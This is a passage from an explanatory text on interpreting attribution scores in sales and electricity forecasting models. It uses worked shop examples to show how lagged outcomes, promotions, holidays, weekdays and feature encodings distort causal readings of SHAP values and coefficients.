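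*ML-IAM v1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the lag's score depends on the modellers' choices. They trained three models to imitate integrated assessment models, the large programs that project energy use and emissions under different policies and technologies. One, the boosted-tree model XGBoost, works recursively and receives the two previous values of the output. The other two are neural networks that receive no past outputs. All three are about equally accurate, explaining 97% to 98.5% of the variance in test data.

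When the models predict carbon dioxide emissions, past emissions score highest in XGBoost, and the carbon price scores highest among its other inputs. In both neural networks, the carbon price scores highest overall. Shin and colleagues write that a large score for a past output "reflects the recursive formulation and not an exogenous driver" (an influence from outside the system). They also say that SHAP values show associations rather than causal relationships.

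This reading is much safer than Shukla's phrase about what drives predictions. Two models forecast emissions well without using past emissions as an input, so a high score for past emissions can't show that a good forecast needs them, let alone that they cause later emissions. The two models also differ from the others in design and in the cases used to score them, so the comparison isn't a controlled test.

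Still, the formulation can't fully explain the high score, because a useless lag would score low in a recursive model too. Some of the imitated programs, such as GCAM, compute each period from the state of the previous one. Others, such as REMIND, solve all periods at once with perfect foresight, so today's emissions can depend on a carbon price planned for decades later. Past emissions can help predict later ones in both kinds of program, and XGBoost's overall ranking combines both kinds.

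### Lag relevance in a single series

When a forecasting model only uses past values of the outcome, its scores can only divide credit among lags. Cardenas and colleagues propose two measures for this case. The autorelevance function is the method described earlier, which replaces one lag at a time. The partial autorelevance function is a Shapley version. It uses the usual payoff, forecast accuracy, as in Zhao and colleagues' TempShap, and measures it as the reduction in mean squared error compared with a forecast that uses the series average for every lag.

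The names of the two new measures could mislead readers who know the classical tools. A partial autocorrelation measures the link between two values after removing the influence of the values in between. The plain autorelevance function is closer to this than the "partial" one, because it leaves the other lags in place. The "partial" one averages over many subsets of lags, so it mixes direct and indirect contributions.

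Both measures did well in simulations. In one, the series switched between two nonlinear rules depending on its value twelve steps earlier, and a neural network's relevance scores correctly identified lags 1, 12 and 13. But in every simulation, the series depended only on its own past values and random shocks, with no hidden condition like demand in World B. The measures would also rate last week's sales as relevant in World B, and they would be correct, because those sales improve the forecast.

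Cardenas and colleagues also analysed the airline data that Shukla used, after taking logarithms and removing the trend and the yearly pattern. The standard model for the transformed series contains no past values. It makes each month's value the sum of a new random shock and weighted shocks from 1, 12 and 13 months earlier. Lags 1, 12 and 13 still get the highest relevance, which is reasonable because a forecaster can't observe the shocks and has to infer them from past values. But if we read the model's equation as causal, forcing one month's value to change without changing its shock would have no effect on any later month.

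## What does a score for an earlier price, promotion or temperature mean?

In World A, last week's promotion still adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 units to today's sales, because last week's extra customers told their neighbours. In World B, nothing carries over. The scores don't match the effects in either world:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of last week's promotion on today's sales | 12 | 0 |
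| Score of last week's promotion | 0 | −12 |

The gap comes from last week's sales, another input, which the promotion changed. Confounding can't explain it, because the shop picks its promotion days at random, and a poor fit can't either, because both models make the best linear forecasts their inputs allow. The coefficient of last week's promotion compares days that had the same sales a week earlier but differ in whether the shop ran a promotion then. In World A, an old promotion can affect today's sales only through last week's sales, which this comparison holds fixed, so the score of 0 is a correct direct effect.

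Li (2023), in *A Forecaster's Review of Judea Pearl's Causality*, warns that adjusting for variables that an intervention affects can bias the estimate of the intervention's effect. A forecasting model that includes lagged sales makes this adjustment for every earlier driver, such as a price or promotion, that influenced those sales.

### Where the −12 comes from

World B's forecaster has to estimate local demand from last week's sales. If there was a promotion, 20 of those units came from the promotion and are no evidence of demand. Subtracting them leaves y(t−7) − 20p(t−7). On average, 60% of any departure of this figure from 100 remains a week later, so the best linear forecast of today's demand is

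$$100+0.6\,[\,y(t-7)-20\,p(t-7)-100\,]=40+0.6\,y(t-7)-12\,p(t-7).$$

The −12 therefore corrects last week's sales as a measure of demand. Sales of 120 last Friday imply demand of 112 today if they were made without a promotion, but only 100 if they were made with one.

A negative score, such as the −12 on the chart, doesn't show that promotions depress later sales. In some trades, customers do stock up during a promotion and then stay away, which also produces a negative score. If stocking up removed 12 units a week later, a forecaster with enough past promotions among its inputs would have a coefficient of −24, half from stocking up and half from the correction.

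Other drivers can get the same correction. Suppose that each extra degree raises ice cream sales by three on the same day, and that yesterday's sales have a coefficient of 0.6 only because they reflect hidden demand. Yesterday's temperature then gets a coefficient of −1.8, which wrongly suggests that a hot day reduces sales the day after. This is the term −φβx(t−1) in Wilkins's equation. It helps a regression estimate the effect of today's temperature correctly, but it doesn't mean that yesterday's temperature affects today's sales.

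### Adding the two scores

In the running example, last week's sales score 12 in both worlds. Adding the score of last week's promotion gives the correct total effects, 12 in World A and 0 in World B. But the sums are correct only because the promotion was the sole reason that last week's sales differed from the baseline. If the shop had sold 130 units last week, with the extra 10 due to chance or strong demand, last week's sales would score 18. The sums would then be 18 and 6, although the promotion's effects would still be 12 and 0.

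Coefficients avoid this problem because they don't depend on what happened in one particular week. Blackwell and Glynn (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data*, consider a standard regression with a treatment x, its previous value and the previous outcome:

$$y(t)=\beta_0+\alpha y(t-1)+\beta_1x(t)+\beta_2x(t-1)+\varepsilon(t).$$

If the treatment is random, its effect one period later is αβ₁ + β₂, where αβ₁ is the part that passes through the previous outcome and β₂ is the rest. For the shop, the formula gives 0.6 × 20 + 0 = 12 in World A and 0.6 × 20 − 12 = 0 in World B. The total is correct in World B even though past sales have no effect there, because the errors in the two parts cancel.

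Most machine-learning models have no such coefficients, but an analyst can do the equivalent by changing two inputs together. Switching on last week's promotion and adding 20 to last week's sales changes the forecast by 12 in World A and 0 in World B. To get the 20, the analyst needs a separate estimate of how much the promotion raised sales at the time.

### The effect over several weeks

A manager deciding whether to run a promotion usually wants to know its effect on all later sales:

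| Weeks after the promotion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 50 |
| World B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The total in World A is 20/(1 − 0.6) = 50. Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, derive the same geometric decline for any system where a fixed share of the outcome carries over and the treatment adds to the outcome. Today's promotion scores 20 in both worlds, but the difference between their totals could decide whether it is worth running. If the promotion costs as much as the profit on 30 units, it makes money in World A and loses money in World B.

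Economists call this sequence of effects an impulse response. It describes the effects of a change at one date. For a lasting change, such as a promotion every Friday, the relevant quantity is the step response, which is the running total of these effects. In World A it is 20, then 32, then 39.2, and it approaches 50.

Local projections are a simple way to estimate an impulse response. The analyst runs separate regressions for sales on the day of the promotion, a week later, two weeks later and so on. The inputs to each regression are the promotion and, if necessary, variables recorded before it, but no sales recorded after it. With plenty of data from the shop, the estimates would be 20, 12 and 7.2 in World A and 20, 0 and 0 in World B. Without last week's sales as an input, a model forecasts less accurately, but it gets the effect of last week's promotion right.

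Rambachan and Shephard (2021), in *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?*, do not assume that effects are linear when they show the conditions under which such estimates are causal. They split the difference in average later outcomes between treated and untreated periods into an average causal effect and a selection bias. The bias is zero if the treatment is independent of all other past, present and future treatments and of what the outcome would be under any sequence of treatments. Under that condition, the local projection for a treatment with many levels, such as a price, is a weighted average of the effects of small changes, with no negative weights.

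Independence from other treatments is easy to overlook. Suppose the shop runs promotions in streaks, as in the last section, so that a promotion is 90% likely a week after another promotion and 10% likely otherwise. In World B, a regression on last week's promotion alone gives it an effect of (0.9 − 0.1) × 20 = 16, because a promotion this week usually follows one last week. Adding this week's promotion to the regression gives the correct estimate of 0. In World A, the regression on both promotions estimates the effect of last week's promotion as about 23 instead of 12, because that promotion also tends to follow earlier ones. Adding sales from two weeks ago, before last week's promotion, corrects this.

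Whether 16 is wrong depends on what produces the streaks. If the shop set its calendar in advance, last week's promotion didn't cause today's, and 16 is biased. But if the manager runs a promotion today because there was one last week, 16 is the total effect. Carlson and Shephard distinguish this total effect from a "direct" effect, which holds later treatments fixed but still includes any effect that passes through later sales. Someone adding a single promotion to an otherwise fixed calendar needs the direct effect.

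### Why coming first doesn't remove confounding

An earlier driver may seem safer to read causally than a current one, because this week's sales can't have caused last week's promotion. *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect* (Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky, 2017) found that political scientists often rely on this idea. In eight prominent journals, 77 articles from 2014 used lagged explanatory variables. In 54 of them, the researchers either said that lagging helped with problems such as reverse causation or gave no reason for it.

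Bellemare and colleagues use causal graphs to show what goes wrong. Suppose that a hidden variable U affects both the driver X and the outcome Y. Today's U can't affect yesterday's driver, so replacing X(t) with X(t−1) seems to solve the problem. But U(t−1) affects X(t−1), and if U persists, it also affects Y(t):

$$X(t-1)\leftarrow U(t-1)\rightarrow U(t)\rightarrow Y(t).$$

Lagging only moves the confounding back one period. It removes the confounding if U doesn't persist, a condition that Bellemare and colleagues call "no dynamics among unobservables". No one can test this condition directly because the data don't contain U.

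World B's hidden demand violates this assumption. Suppose the manager can see when demand is strong and prefers to run promotions then, so demand averages 105 on promotion days and 95 on other days. A week later, 75% of that difference remains. Sales would therefore be 7.5 units higher a week after a promotion than a week after an ordinary day, even if the earlier promotion had no effect and the shop ran none today. Lagging would be safe if each week's demand were independent of the last, but then World B's past sales wouldn't help to predict later ones. Forecasters use lagged outcomes because conditions tend to persist, so they have particular reason to doubt this assumption.

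Bellemare and colleagues also simulated 100 units over 50 periods. They compared a regression on the current driver, which ignores the confounding, with a regression on the lagged driver, and measured each one's error against the true effect of the driver it used. When the current driver had a true effect of 2, the lagged regression had the larger typical error once the hidden variable's persistence exceeded about 0.5, or 0.25 when the confounding was stronger. When the driver had no effect, the lagged regression almost always gave a statistically significant estimate unless the persistence was low. Estimates were biased even when the lagged driver was the true cause and the regression included the previous outcome.

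The finding that lagging can be worse than ignoring the problem depends on the driver having a sizeable effect. When the true effect is zero, the formula from Bellemare and colleagues implies that lagging multiplies the bias by the hidden variable's persistence, which is below 1, and so reduces it. But with 5,000 observations, even a small bias is enough to produce a significant result. The researchers accept lagged drivers when there is no hidden confounder and the effect takes one period to appear.

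### When past sales decide the next promotion

Managers often respond to a bad week with a promotion or a price cut. Last week's sales then confound the effect of this week's promotion and mediate the effect of last week's promotion. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe the same problem in HIV treatment. Doctors tended to give the drug AZT to patients with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. A low count predicts a worse outcome, so an analysis that ignores the count can make a useless drug look harmful. But earlier doses of AZT also affect the count, so including it in a regression can distort the estimated effect of those doses.

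A simplified version of World B shows the difficulty. Hidden demand is either 80 or 100 units, with equal probability, and stays the same for two weeks. In the first week, the shop tosses a coin to decide whether to run a promotion, which adds 20 units to that week's sales. The shop then runs a promotion in the second week with a probability of 80% if the first week's sales were 80, 50% if they were 100, and 20% if they were 120. A second promotion also adds 20 units, and the first doesn't directly affect the second week's sales. The table gives the estimated effects on the second week's sales.

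| Method | This week's promotion (true effect: 20) | Last week's promotion (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without last week's sales | 13.4 | −2.0 |
| Regression with last week's sales | 20 | −20 |
| Sequential g-estimation | 20 | 0 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 20 | 0 |

A regression that omits last week's sales understates the effect of this week's promotion, because the promotion tends to come when demand is weak. Including last week's sales fixes that but gives last week's promotion a coefficient of −20. This is the same correction as the −12 in World B, but larger because demand here persists completely. Neither regression has the right coefficients for both promotions, so a chart of scores from either model would be wrong about at least one.

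Sequential g-estimation, which Blackwell and Glynn recommend to political scientists, estimates the effects one at a time, starting with the most recent:

1. Regress this week's sales on both promotions and last week's sales, and keep only the effect of this week's promotion, which is 20.
2. Subtract 20 from this week's sales wherever there was a promotion. What remains is an estimate of what the shop would have sold without it.
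3. Regress the result on last week's promotion, using only controls recorded before that promotion. The estimated effect is 0.

The formula αβ₁ + β₂ would also work here, since the coefficient of last week's sales is 1 and 1 × 20 − 20 = 0. Blackwell and Glynn show that the two methods are nearly equivalent when the previous outcome is the only control that changes over time. The formula can fail if another control also changes, such as a competitor's price that reacts to one promotion and influences the next. In their example, a country's welfare spending may affect terrorism partly by strengthening the state, and conditions in the country may affect later spending.

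Robins and colleagues instead weight each case by the inverse of the probability of the treatment it received, given its history. In the shop, a promotion after sales of 120 had a probability of 20%, so it counts five times. A promotion after sales of 80 had a probability of 80%, so it counts 1.25 times. In the weighted data, this week's promotion is unrelated to last week's sales, so a regression can leave those sales out.

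Both methods require data on every confounder. G-estimation also needs a good model of sales, while weighting needs a good model of how the manager decides. A shop that sets prices by a written rule may know the decision process exactly, which favours weighting. But if the rule is to run a promotion after every bad week, there are no bad weeks without a promotion that could be given extra weight. Robins and colleagues advise against weighting in such cases, giving the example of a study of exposure to an industrial chemical in which people who are off work are never exposed. Over many periods the weights can also become very large, which makes the estimates erratic, though they offer a stabilised version that reduces this problem.

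The analyst still has to choose which effect to estimate. Last week's promotion has no effect on this week's sales if the shop's plans are fixed. But it raises last week's sales by 20, which makes the manager 30 percentage points less likely to run a promotion this week. If the effect includes that reaction, the total is −0.3 × 20 = −6, because a promotion this week would also raise sales by 20.

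### Planned promotions and weather forecasts

A forecast for next Friday can include Friday's planned promotion, and planners often change such inputs to see how the forecast changes. That change is reliable only if the model has estimated the promotion's effect correctly, and the estimate can be wrong because people plan promotions around the demand they expect. Suppose a promotion adds 20 units to a shop's sales. The shop runs one on every festival day, when sales would be 30 units higher anyway, and these days make up half of its promotions. A model without a festival flag estimates that promotions add 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 units. Its forecasts are right on average as long as the shop keeps planning promotions the same way. But adding a promotion on an ordinary Friday raises the forecast by 35 units and sales by only 20.

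*Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series* (Rambachan and Shephard, 2019) allows decision-makers to plan ahead, choosing a treatment by the results they expect, even if their expectations are biased. The choice must depend on what is already in the record and not on hidden information about the outcome. A manager who plans promotions using only past sales and past promotions meets this condition, but one who also plans around an unrecorded festival doesn't. Rambachan and Shephard (2021) add that the record must not fully determine the choice, as it would if the manager ran a promotion after every bad week.

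A partial check is to add next week's planned promotion to a model of this week's sales. If the model's predictions depend on the plan, the plan probably contains information about demand that the other inputs lack. Customers may also have heard about the promotion and be waiting for it. Both papers by Rambachan and Shephard, and the one by Carlson and Shephard, assume that outcomes don't depend on future treatments, which rules out this kind of waiting. If the shop advertises the promotion in advance, it makes more sense to treat the announcement as the intervention and use its date.

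Weather forecasts raise a different problem, because the input isn't the real temperature. Carlson and Shephard give a formula for the effect a regression estimates from an imperfect measure of the treatment. If a thermometer adds random error with a variance of 4 to temperatures with a variance of 16, the estimated effect is 16/20, or 80%, of the true one. A good weather forecast doesn't cause this shrinkage, because it varies less than the real temperature and its errors are unrelated to what it predicted. The same formula then gives 100%.

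A weather forecast can also affect sales directly. If people buy charcoal on Thursday because Wednesday's forecast predicted a warm weekend, those sales happen whether or not the weekend is warm. The forecast and the temperature are then separate causes, and a model that receives only one of them will attribute some of the other's effect to it.

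## Are weekdays and holidays causes?

A manager can cancel a promotion but can't change the day of the week. An explanation of a sales forecast still scores both in units of sales. If Saturday scores 30, a reader may naturally conclude that the shop sells 30 more units because it is Saturday. Researchers disagree about whether such a difference can be a causal effect.

### What "because it is Saturday" could mean

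Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that something is a cause only if it could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He compares three explanations of a student's good exam result: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. Coaching can be a cause because the teacher could have withheld it. Being a woman is an attribute, and it can't be a cause because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. Studying is a hard case because she chose to do it and nobody could simply assign it to her. A claim that an attribute caused something only reports an association, such as women doing better than men on the exam.

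Each case in a forecaster's data is a day, and the weekday is an attribute of that day. Saturday 14 March 2026 could have been wetter or had no promotion, but it could not have been a Tuesday and remained the same day. On Holland's view, the 30 units are therefore only a comparison of Saturdays with other days. Attributes can still help in causal work. Holland (2003) argues in *Causation and Race* that race is not a causal variable but can help show how the effects of real causes differ. Similarly, if a promotion adds 20 units on a Tuesday and 35 on a Saturday, the manager can use the weekday to decide when to run it.

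In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) rejects the idea that only possible treatments can be causes. In a structural causal model, which describes how each quantity responds to the others, the effect of X is what happens when X takes a new value and the quantities that depend on it respond. It doesn't matter whether anyone could change X that way. For example, the pressure in a tyre changes only when the temperature, the volume or the amount of air changes, but we can still talk about how tyre pressure affects the ride.

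Pearl criticises an argument by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, who object to "the effect of obesity" because diet and exercise could produce the same weight but different death rates. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which also criticises Hernán and Taubman's approach, quotes Hernán asking why anyone would estimate an effect "that is not well defined". *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* defends the approach, arguing that a hypothetical intervention should be specific but doesn't have to be feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to* VanderWeele and others, answer that the approach never makes clear what an intervention is.

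"Because it is Saturday" fails the epidemiologists' test, because it doesn't specify what would be different on a Tuesday. The shop may be open longer on Saturdays, customers may have more free time, and many may have been paid the day before. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* describes a similar problem with country of birth. That paper notes that some researchers replace it with components that could in principle change, such as skin colour and genes in a study of skin cancer. The same approach turns Saturday into several clearer questions:

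| Change | Who could make it? |
|---|---|
| Keep Saturday opening hours on a Tuesday | The shop |
| Pay wages on Thursday instead of Friday | Employers |
| Move a public holiday from Thursday to Monday | The government |
| Make this Tuesday a Saturday | Nobody |

Pearl could reply that a complete model would also answer the last question. In *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he distinguishes using a model from building one. Once the model specifies everything that responds to the weekday, we can calculate the effect of changing the weekday. This is a good defence of the concept, but it doesn't help someone who only has a score. In the discussion below the post, Pearl says that nobody can predict the effect of a cause with unspecified side effects.

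The epidemiologists' demand is the most useful one for reading scores. Suppose that 10 of Saturday's 30 extra units come from longer opening hours and 20 from free time. Keeping Saturday hours on a Tuesday would then add 10 units, not 30. A Saturday flag can't separate the two effects, because the longer hours and the free time always occur together. The shop would need days with one but not the other, such as a public holiday on a Tuesday or a Saturday when it closes early.

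*Seasonality* (Granger, 1978) lists four possible causes of seasonal patterns: the calendar itself, timing decisions such as school holidays, the weather, and expectations. Its example of expectations is British egg prices in the early 1960s. Battery hens laid steadily all year, but the Egg Marketing Board's fixed prices followed the seasons. When asked why, the Board replied that "the housewives expect it", and the pattern soon disappeared. A model trained on the earlier prices could have given the month a high attribution score, but prices depended on the month only through the Board's pricing habit, which it was free to drop.

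### Why the date is unusually easy to study

Sales can't change the date, which rules out reverse causation for weekdays, whereas high sales can lead a manager to change the price. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*, similarly note that a person's happiness doesn't influence the day of the week. Confounding is also less of a problem than usual, because nothing else in the shop's causal graph affects the weekday, so no back-door path starts there. If we accept Pearl's definition, the average difference between Saturdays and other days is the total effect of the weekday, given enough weeks of data. Public holidays can be treated as causes almost as safely, since governments set most of them long in advance and not in response to one shop's sales.

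That total includes everything that follows the calendar. If a street market next to the shop opens every Saturday, its visitors account for some of the 30 units. If the market moves to Sunday, those visitors will come on Sunday instead. Unrelated events can also fall on particular dates, especially when the data cover only a few years. Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, trained their models on data from early 2020 to March 2022. This period has only two Aprils, one in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models' inputs included counts of cases and deaths, but some of what the models learned about April may still come from the pandemic.

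Granger points out that the calendar can also make unrelated monthly series rise and fall together, because months differ in their number of working days. For example, a factory's output and a country's imports may both be higher in months with 23 working days than in months with 20. Adding the number of working days as an input removes this source of correlation.

A score for Saturday is often smaller than Saturday's total effect, because the attribution method assigns part of that effect to other inputs. If the model also has an input for opening hours, for instance, the Saturday flag gets only the part of the difference that those hours don't explain. The method also assigns part of the effect to past sales, which are an input to most forecasting models.

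### Saturdays and the seven-day lag

Suppose that, without promotions, the shop sells 130 units on Saturdays and 100 on other days. The running model has a constant of 40 and a coefficient of 0.6 for sales a week earlier. Last Saturday's sales were also high, so they already explain part of this Saturday's forecast:

| Part of the forecast | Ordinary day | Saturday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
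| Constant | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.6 × sales a week earlier | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| Saturday flag | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Forecast | 100 | 130 | 30 |

The flag gets 12 of the 30 units and the lag gets 18, in both World A and World B. To see what this means for a decision, suppose that the whole difference comes from longer opening hours, and that the manager starts keeping those hours every Wednesday. Sales on Wednesdays would rise by these amounts:

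| | First week | Second week | Third week | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 12 | 19.2 | 23.5 | 30 |
| World B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In World A, the longer hours bring in 12 extra customers on the first Wednesday, and word of mouth brings more in later weeks, so the flag's score of 12 is the correct effect of extending the hours once. In World B, the same change adds 30 units immediately, so the score understates its effect by more than half. The attribution assigns the other 18 units to the lag only because last Saturday was also a Saturday.

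Statisticians have another way to write this model, which gives Saturday all 30 units. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Dynamic regression*, describe models that apply the lag only to the part of the outcome that the other inputs don't explain. For the shop, such a model would be

$$y(t)=100+30\,\text{Sat}(t)+a(t),\qquad a(t)=0.6\,a(t-7)+e(t),$$

where Sat(t) is 1 on Saturdays and 0 otherwise, and e(t) is noise. Eliminating a(t) gives

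$$y(t)=40+0.6\,y(t-7)+30\,\text{Sat}(t)-18\,\text{Sat}(t-7)+e(t).$$

A date always falls on the same weekday as the date seven days earlier, so Sat(t) and Sat(t−7) are equal. Their coefficients sum to 30 − 18 = 12. The two models therefore make the same forecasts, so more data can't show whether Saturday should score 12 or 30.

Hamaker and Mulder warn that the two kinds of model usually fit data differently and that their coefficients must be interpreted differently. The shop is an exception because its lag is exactly one week. A 2010 post on R-bloggers finds that the two kinds forecast about equally well, but favors the second because its coefficients have their usual interpretation. That is a good reason to prefer it in World B. In World A, 30 is the long-run effect of a weekly change, but it is too high for a single day.

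A one-day lag can produce stranger scores. If yesterday's sales have a coefficient of 0.6, Saturday's high sales add 18 units to Sunday's forecast. Sundays are ordinary days in this example, so the Sunday flag has to subtract those 18 units. A chart would then show Sunday lowering sales, although the shop sells as much on Sundays as on Mondays.

In Ghanavati and Mosallaei's most accurate model, the previous day's demand had the largest average SHAP score, at 8,470 megawatt-hours. The weekday came second with 5,871, and demand seven days earlier had 1,948. When they retrained the model without any past demand, its typical error rose by 36%. But a version with only weather and calendar inputs explained 86% of the variance in demand, compared with 92% for the full model. Much of the information behind past demand's high scores was therefore also available from the other inputs.

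Ghanavati and Mosallaei call past demand the most critical group of inputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never retrained the model without the weather inputs or without the calendar inputs.

Another solution is to give past sales no score of their own. In *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, Feddersen and Cleophas (2024) use past data to estimate a general level of demand, then add separate effects for inputs such as the weekday, promotions and holidays. They call these inputs "causal covariates", but explain that the model neither proves nor assumes causality in the strict sense. The label only means that an analyst thinks the input should have its own effect. A manager who sees the label without this explanation could easily think the model has identified causes.

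### When last week had a holiday

Holidays don't recur every seven days, so the lag can mislead the forecaster. Suppose that a holiday last Thursday cut sales by 60 units, from 100 to 40. This Thursday is an ordinary day, but its lagged input is 40, which scores 0.6 × (−60) = −36. The table shows what happens with and without an input for "holiday last week":

| | World A | World B, with the flag | World B, without the flag |
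|---|---|---|---|
| Score of last week's sales | −36 | −36 | −36 |
| Score of "holiday last week" | 0 | 36 | – |
| Forecast | 64 | 100 | 64 |
| Expected sales | 64 | 100 | 100 |

In World A, the holiday does reduce this week's sales, because fewer customers came last week and so fewer told their neighbours. In World B, demand is back to normal, but without the flag, the lag would make the forecast about 36 units too low. The flag's score of 36 corrects that error, just as last week's promotion scored −12 because it had made demand look stronger than it was. Holidays have no effect on sales a week later in World B, though a reader might take the positive score to mean that they increase them.

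The same 36-unit error can remove most of a forecast when holidays are a week apart, as Christmas Day and New Year's Day always are. If each holiday cuts that day's sales by 60 and World B's forecaster has only a flag for today's holiday, it will predict 40 + 0.6 × 40 − 60 = 4 units for New Year's Day, when the shop should expect 40.

*Modeling public holidays in load forecasting* (Ziel, 2018) compares three common ways to handle holidays in electricity data: removing them, treating them as Sundays and giving them their own flags. But a correct flag on the holiday doesn't change the low sales figure that the model receives a week later. The shop could replace that figure with an estimate of normal sales. If it enters 100 instead of 40, the forecast will be correct in World B but 36 units too high in World A.

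These errors can help show which world the shop is in. A holiday changes last week's sales for a reason unrelated to local demand. If sales a week later average 64, past sales probably affect later ones, as in World A, whereas an average of 100 would make World B more likely. Ten holidays would be enough to distinguish them in this example, since World B's sales typically vary by only about 10 units from day to day. Ordinary Saturdays can't provide this test because the day a week later is also a Saturday.

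The test assumes that the holiday has no other effect on the following week. Granger notes that a factory with spare capacity can increase production on the working days around Christmas to make up for the break. Customers may also postpone shopping until after a holiday, which would raise later sales and could hide a real effect of word of mouth.

### The hour of day as a confounder

Calendar inputs can also correct the scores of other inputs. Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction*, analysed two years of hourly electricity demand from the Upper Great Plains in the United States. Humid air should increase demand because it makes people use more cooling, but the correlation between humidity and demand was −0.07. Ma and colleagues explain this by the hour of day, because humidity peaks at about six in the morning, when people use relatively little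 electricity.

After adjustment for hour and temperature, demand rose with humidity in hot weather, above about 75°F, by as much as 300 megawatts between the least and most humid conditions. In milder weather, the relationship largely disappeared. Because this comparison also separates hot hours from mild ones, the time of day may not explain the whole change of sign.

Ma and colleagues compared two ways to estimate the effect of temperature on demand. Both measure how far the temperature is from 56°F, where heating and cooling needs are lowest, and use a separate coefficient for each month. One method first fits demand to temperature, then fits the daily cycle to what is left. The other fits temperature and the daily cycle together.

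Fitting temperature first credits it with any effect it shares with the hour. Summer middays are both hot and busy, so this method exaggerates the effect of heat in summer. Its coefficients differed from the joint method's by 47.8%, and its percentage error on new data was 12.5% higher. In a linear model, the attribution scores for temperature would change in the same proportion as the coefficients.

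The 47.8% is a difference between two estimates, not an error measured against a known effect. Ma and colleagues, who work at a firm called Causify, prove that the joint method gives the causal effect if their causal graph is correct, but the graph is an assumption based on their knowledge of the subject. More accurate forecasts are a good reason to fit the hour and temperature together, but they don't show that the graph is right. The researchers also left out the weekday and past demand. Leaving out the weekday probably does little harm here, since weekends hardly affect the temperature. They warn that simply adding past demand could obscure causal relationships.

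Including the hour in the model makes the temperature score easier to read causally, but the hour's own score still isn't its total effect. The time of day affects demand partly by changing the temperature, and that part is counted in the temperature score. Sunlight also affects demand partly through temperature. In July, brighter sunlight seems to increase electricity demand, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to the sun warming the air. A model that also includes temperature would separate this warming effect from the reduced need for lighting.

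A calendar input that is too coarse leaves some confounding in place. In an example from the blog Data Colada, the average temperature rises from 39 degrees on 1 March to 50 degrees on 31 March. A flag for March treats all these days alike, so the 11-degree seasonal difference can still distort the estimated effect of temperature. Weekly flags leave about a quarter of that difference. The blog recommends using the historical average temperature for each date instead.

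### How the encoding changes the scores

Most models need the weekday encoded as numbers, and the choice of encoding can change the explanation without changing the forecast. A common choice is one-hot encoding, which uses a separate flag for each day and sets exactly one to 1. Analysts often drop one flag because the other six determine it.

Take a forecaster without lags that predicts 130 units on Saturdays and 100 on other days. Its average forecast is 104.3, so a Saturday's scores must add up to 25.7. The table compares two ways to write the same model:

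| Model | Score of the Saturday flag | Score of each other flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100, plus 30 if it is Saturday | 25.7 | – |
| 130, minus 30 if any of the other six flags is 1 | – | 4.3 |

In the second version, Saturday's sales are high because it isn't Monday, isn't Tuesday and so on, and each of these facts gets 4.3 units. The six scores again add up to 25.7, which is less than 30 because the baseline includes Saturdays. Holland emphasises that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and here the alternative is an average day rather than a Tuesday.

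Marginal Shapley values also create impossible days. Suppose a model has all seven weekday flags and the day being explained is a Saturday. If the method keeps only the Saturday flag, it takes the other six from a randomly chosen day. Six times out of seven, one of those flags will also be 1, so the model receives a day that is both Saturday and, for example, Tuesday. If the method instead keeps the other six flags and replaces the Saturday flag, all seven will usually be 0. A linear model just adds up the flags' contributions, but a decision tree may give very different answers depending on which flag it checks first.

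Sine and cosine pairs have a similar problem. They represent the hour as a point on a circle, so that 23:00 is close to midnight. At 06:00 the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0, while at noon they are 0 and −1. Combining the sine from 06:00 with the cosine from noon gives (1, −1), which is outside the circle and so doesn't represent any time.

The separate scores for the sine and cosine also depend on which hour the encoding counts from. Suppose demand follows a smooth daily wave and is 10 units above average at its 18:00 peak. If the encoding counts hours from midnight, the sine gets all 10 units at that time. If it counts from 03:00, the sine and cosine get 5 each. Only the sum of the two scores describes the effect of the hour on the forecast.

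Granger shows that a fixed monthly pattern can be written with cosine waves or with twelve month flags. But a single sine and cosine pair can only produce one smooth wave. If the shop's forecaster used one pair for the weekday, its best fit would predict 113 units on Saturdays instead of 130, and about 110 on Fridays and Sundays. A seven-day lag would then make up some of the difference and get a higher score. Feddersen and Cleophas let sine and cosine inputs influence the weekday and holiday effects but don't give these inputs separate effects, so the inputs don't have to be explained on their own.

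Overlapping inputs split the credit further. Ghanavati and Mosallaei's models receive the weekday as a number from 0 to 6, along with flags for weekends, holidays, ordinary workdays and "bridge days", which fall between a holiday and a weekend. The weekday's score of 5,871 therefore excludes any credit given to the weekend flag.

Grouping such inputs can change the scores of inputs outside the group. Imagine a café whose forecast falls by 60 units if a Saturday flag, a weekend flag or a holiday flag is 1, with no further reduction if more than one is. On a Saturday that is also a holiday, compared with an ordinary workday, the Shapley values are:

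| Inputs | Saturday flag | Weekend flag | Holiday flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored separately | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Saturday and weekend flags grouped | −30 together | | −30 |

Grouping the flags changes the holiday's score from −20 to −30, although the model and the forecast stay the same. The grouped version is easier to defend, because the holiday's score shouldn't depend on how many columns represent the weekend.

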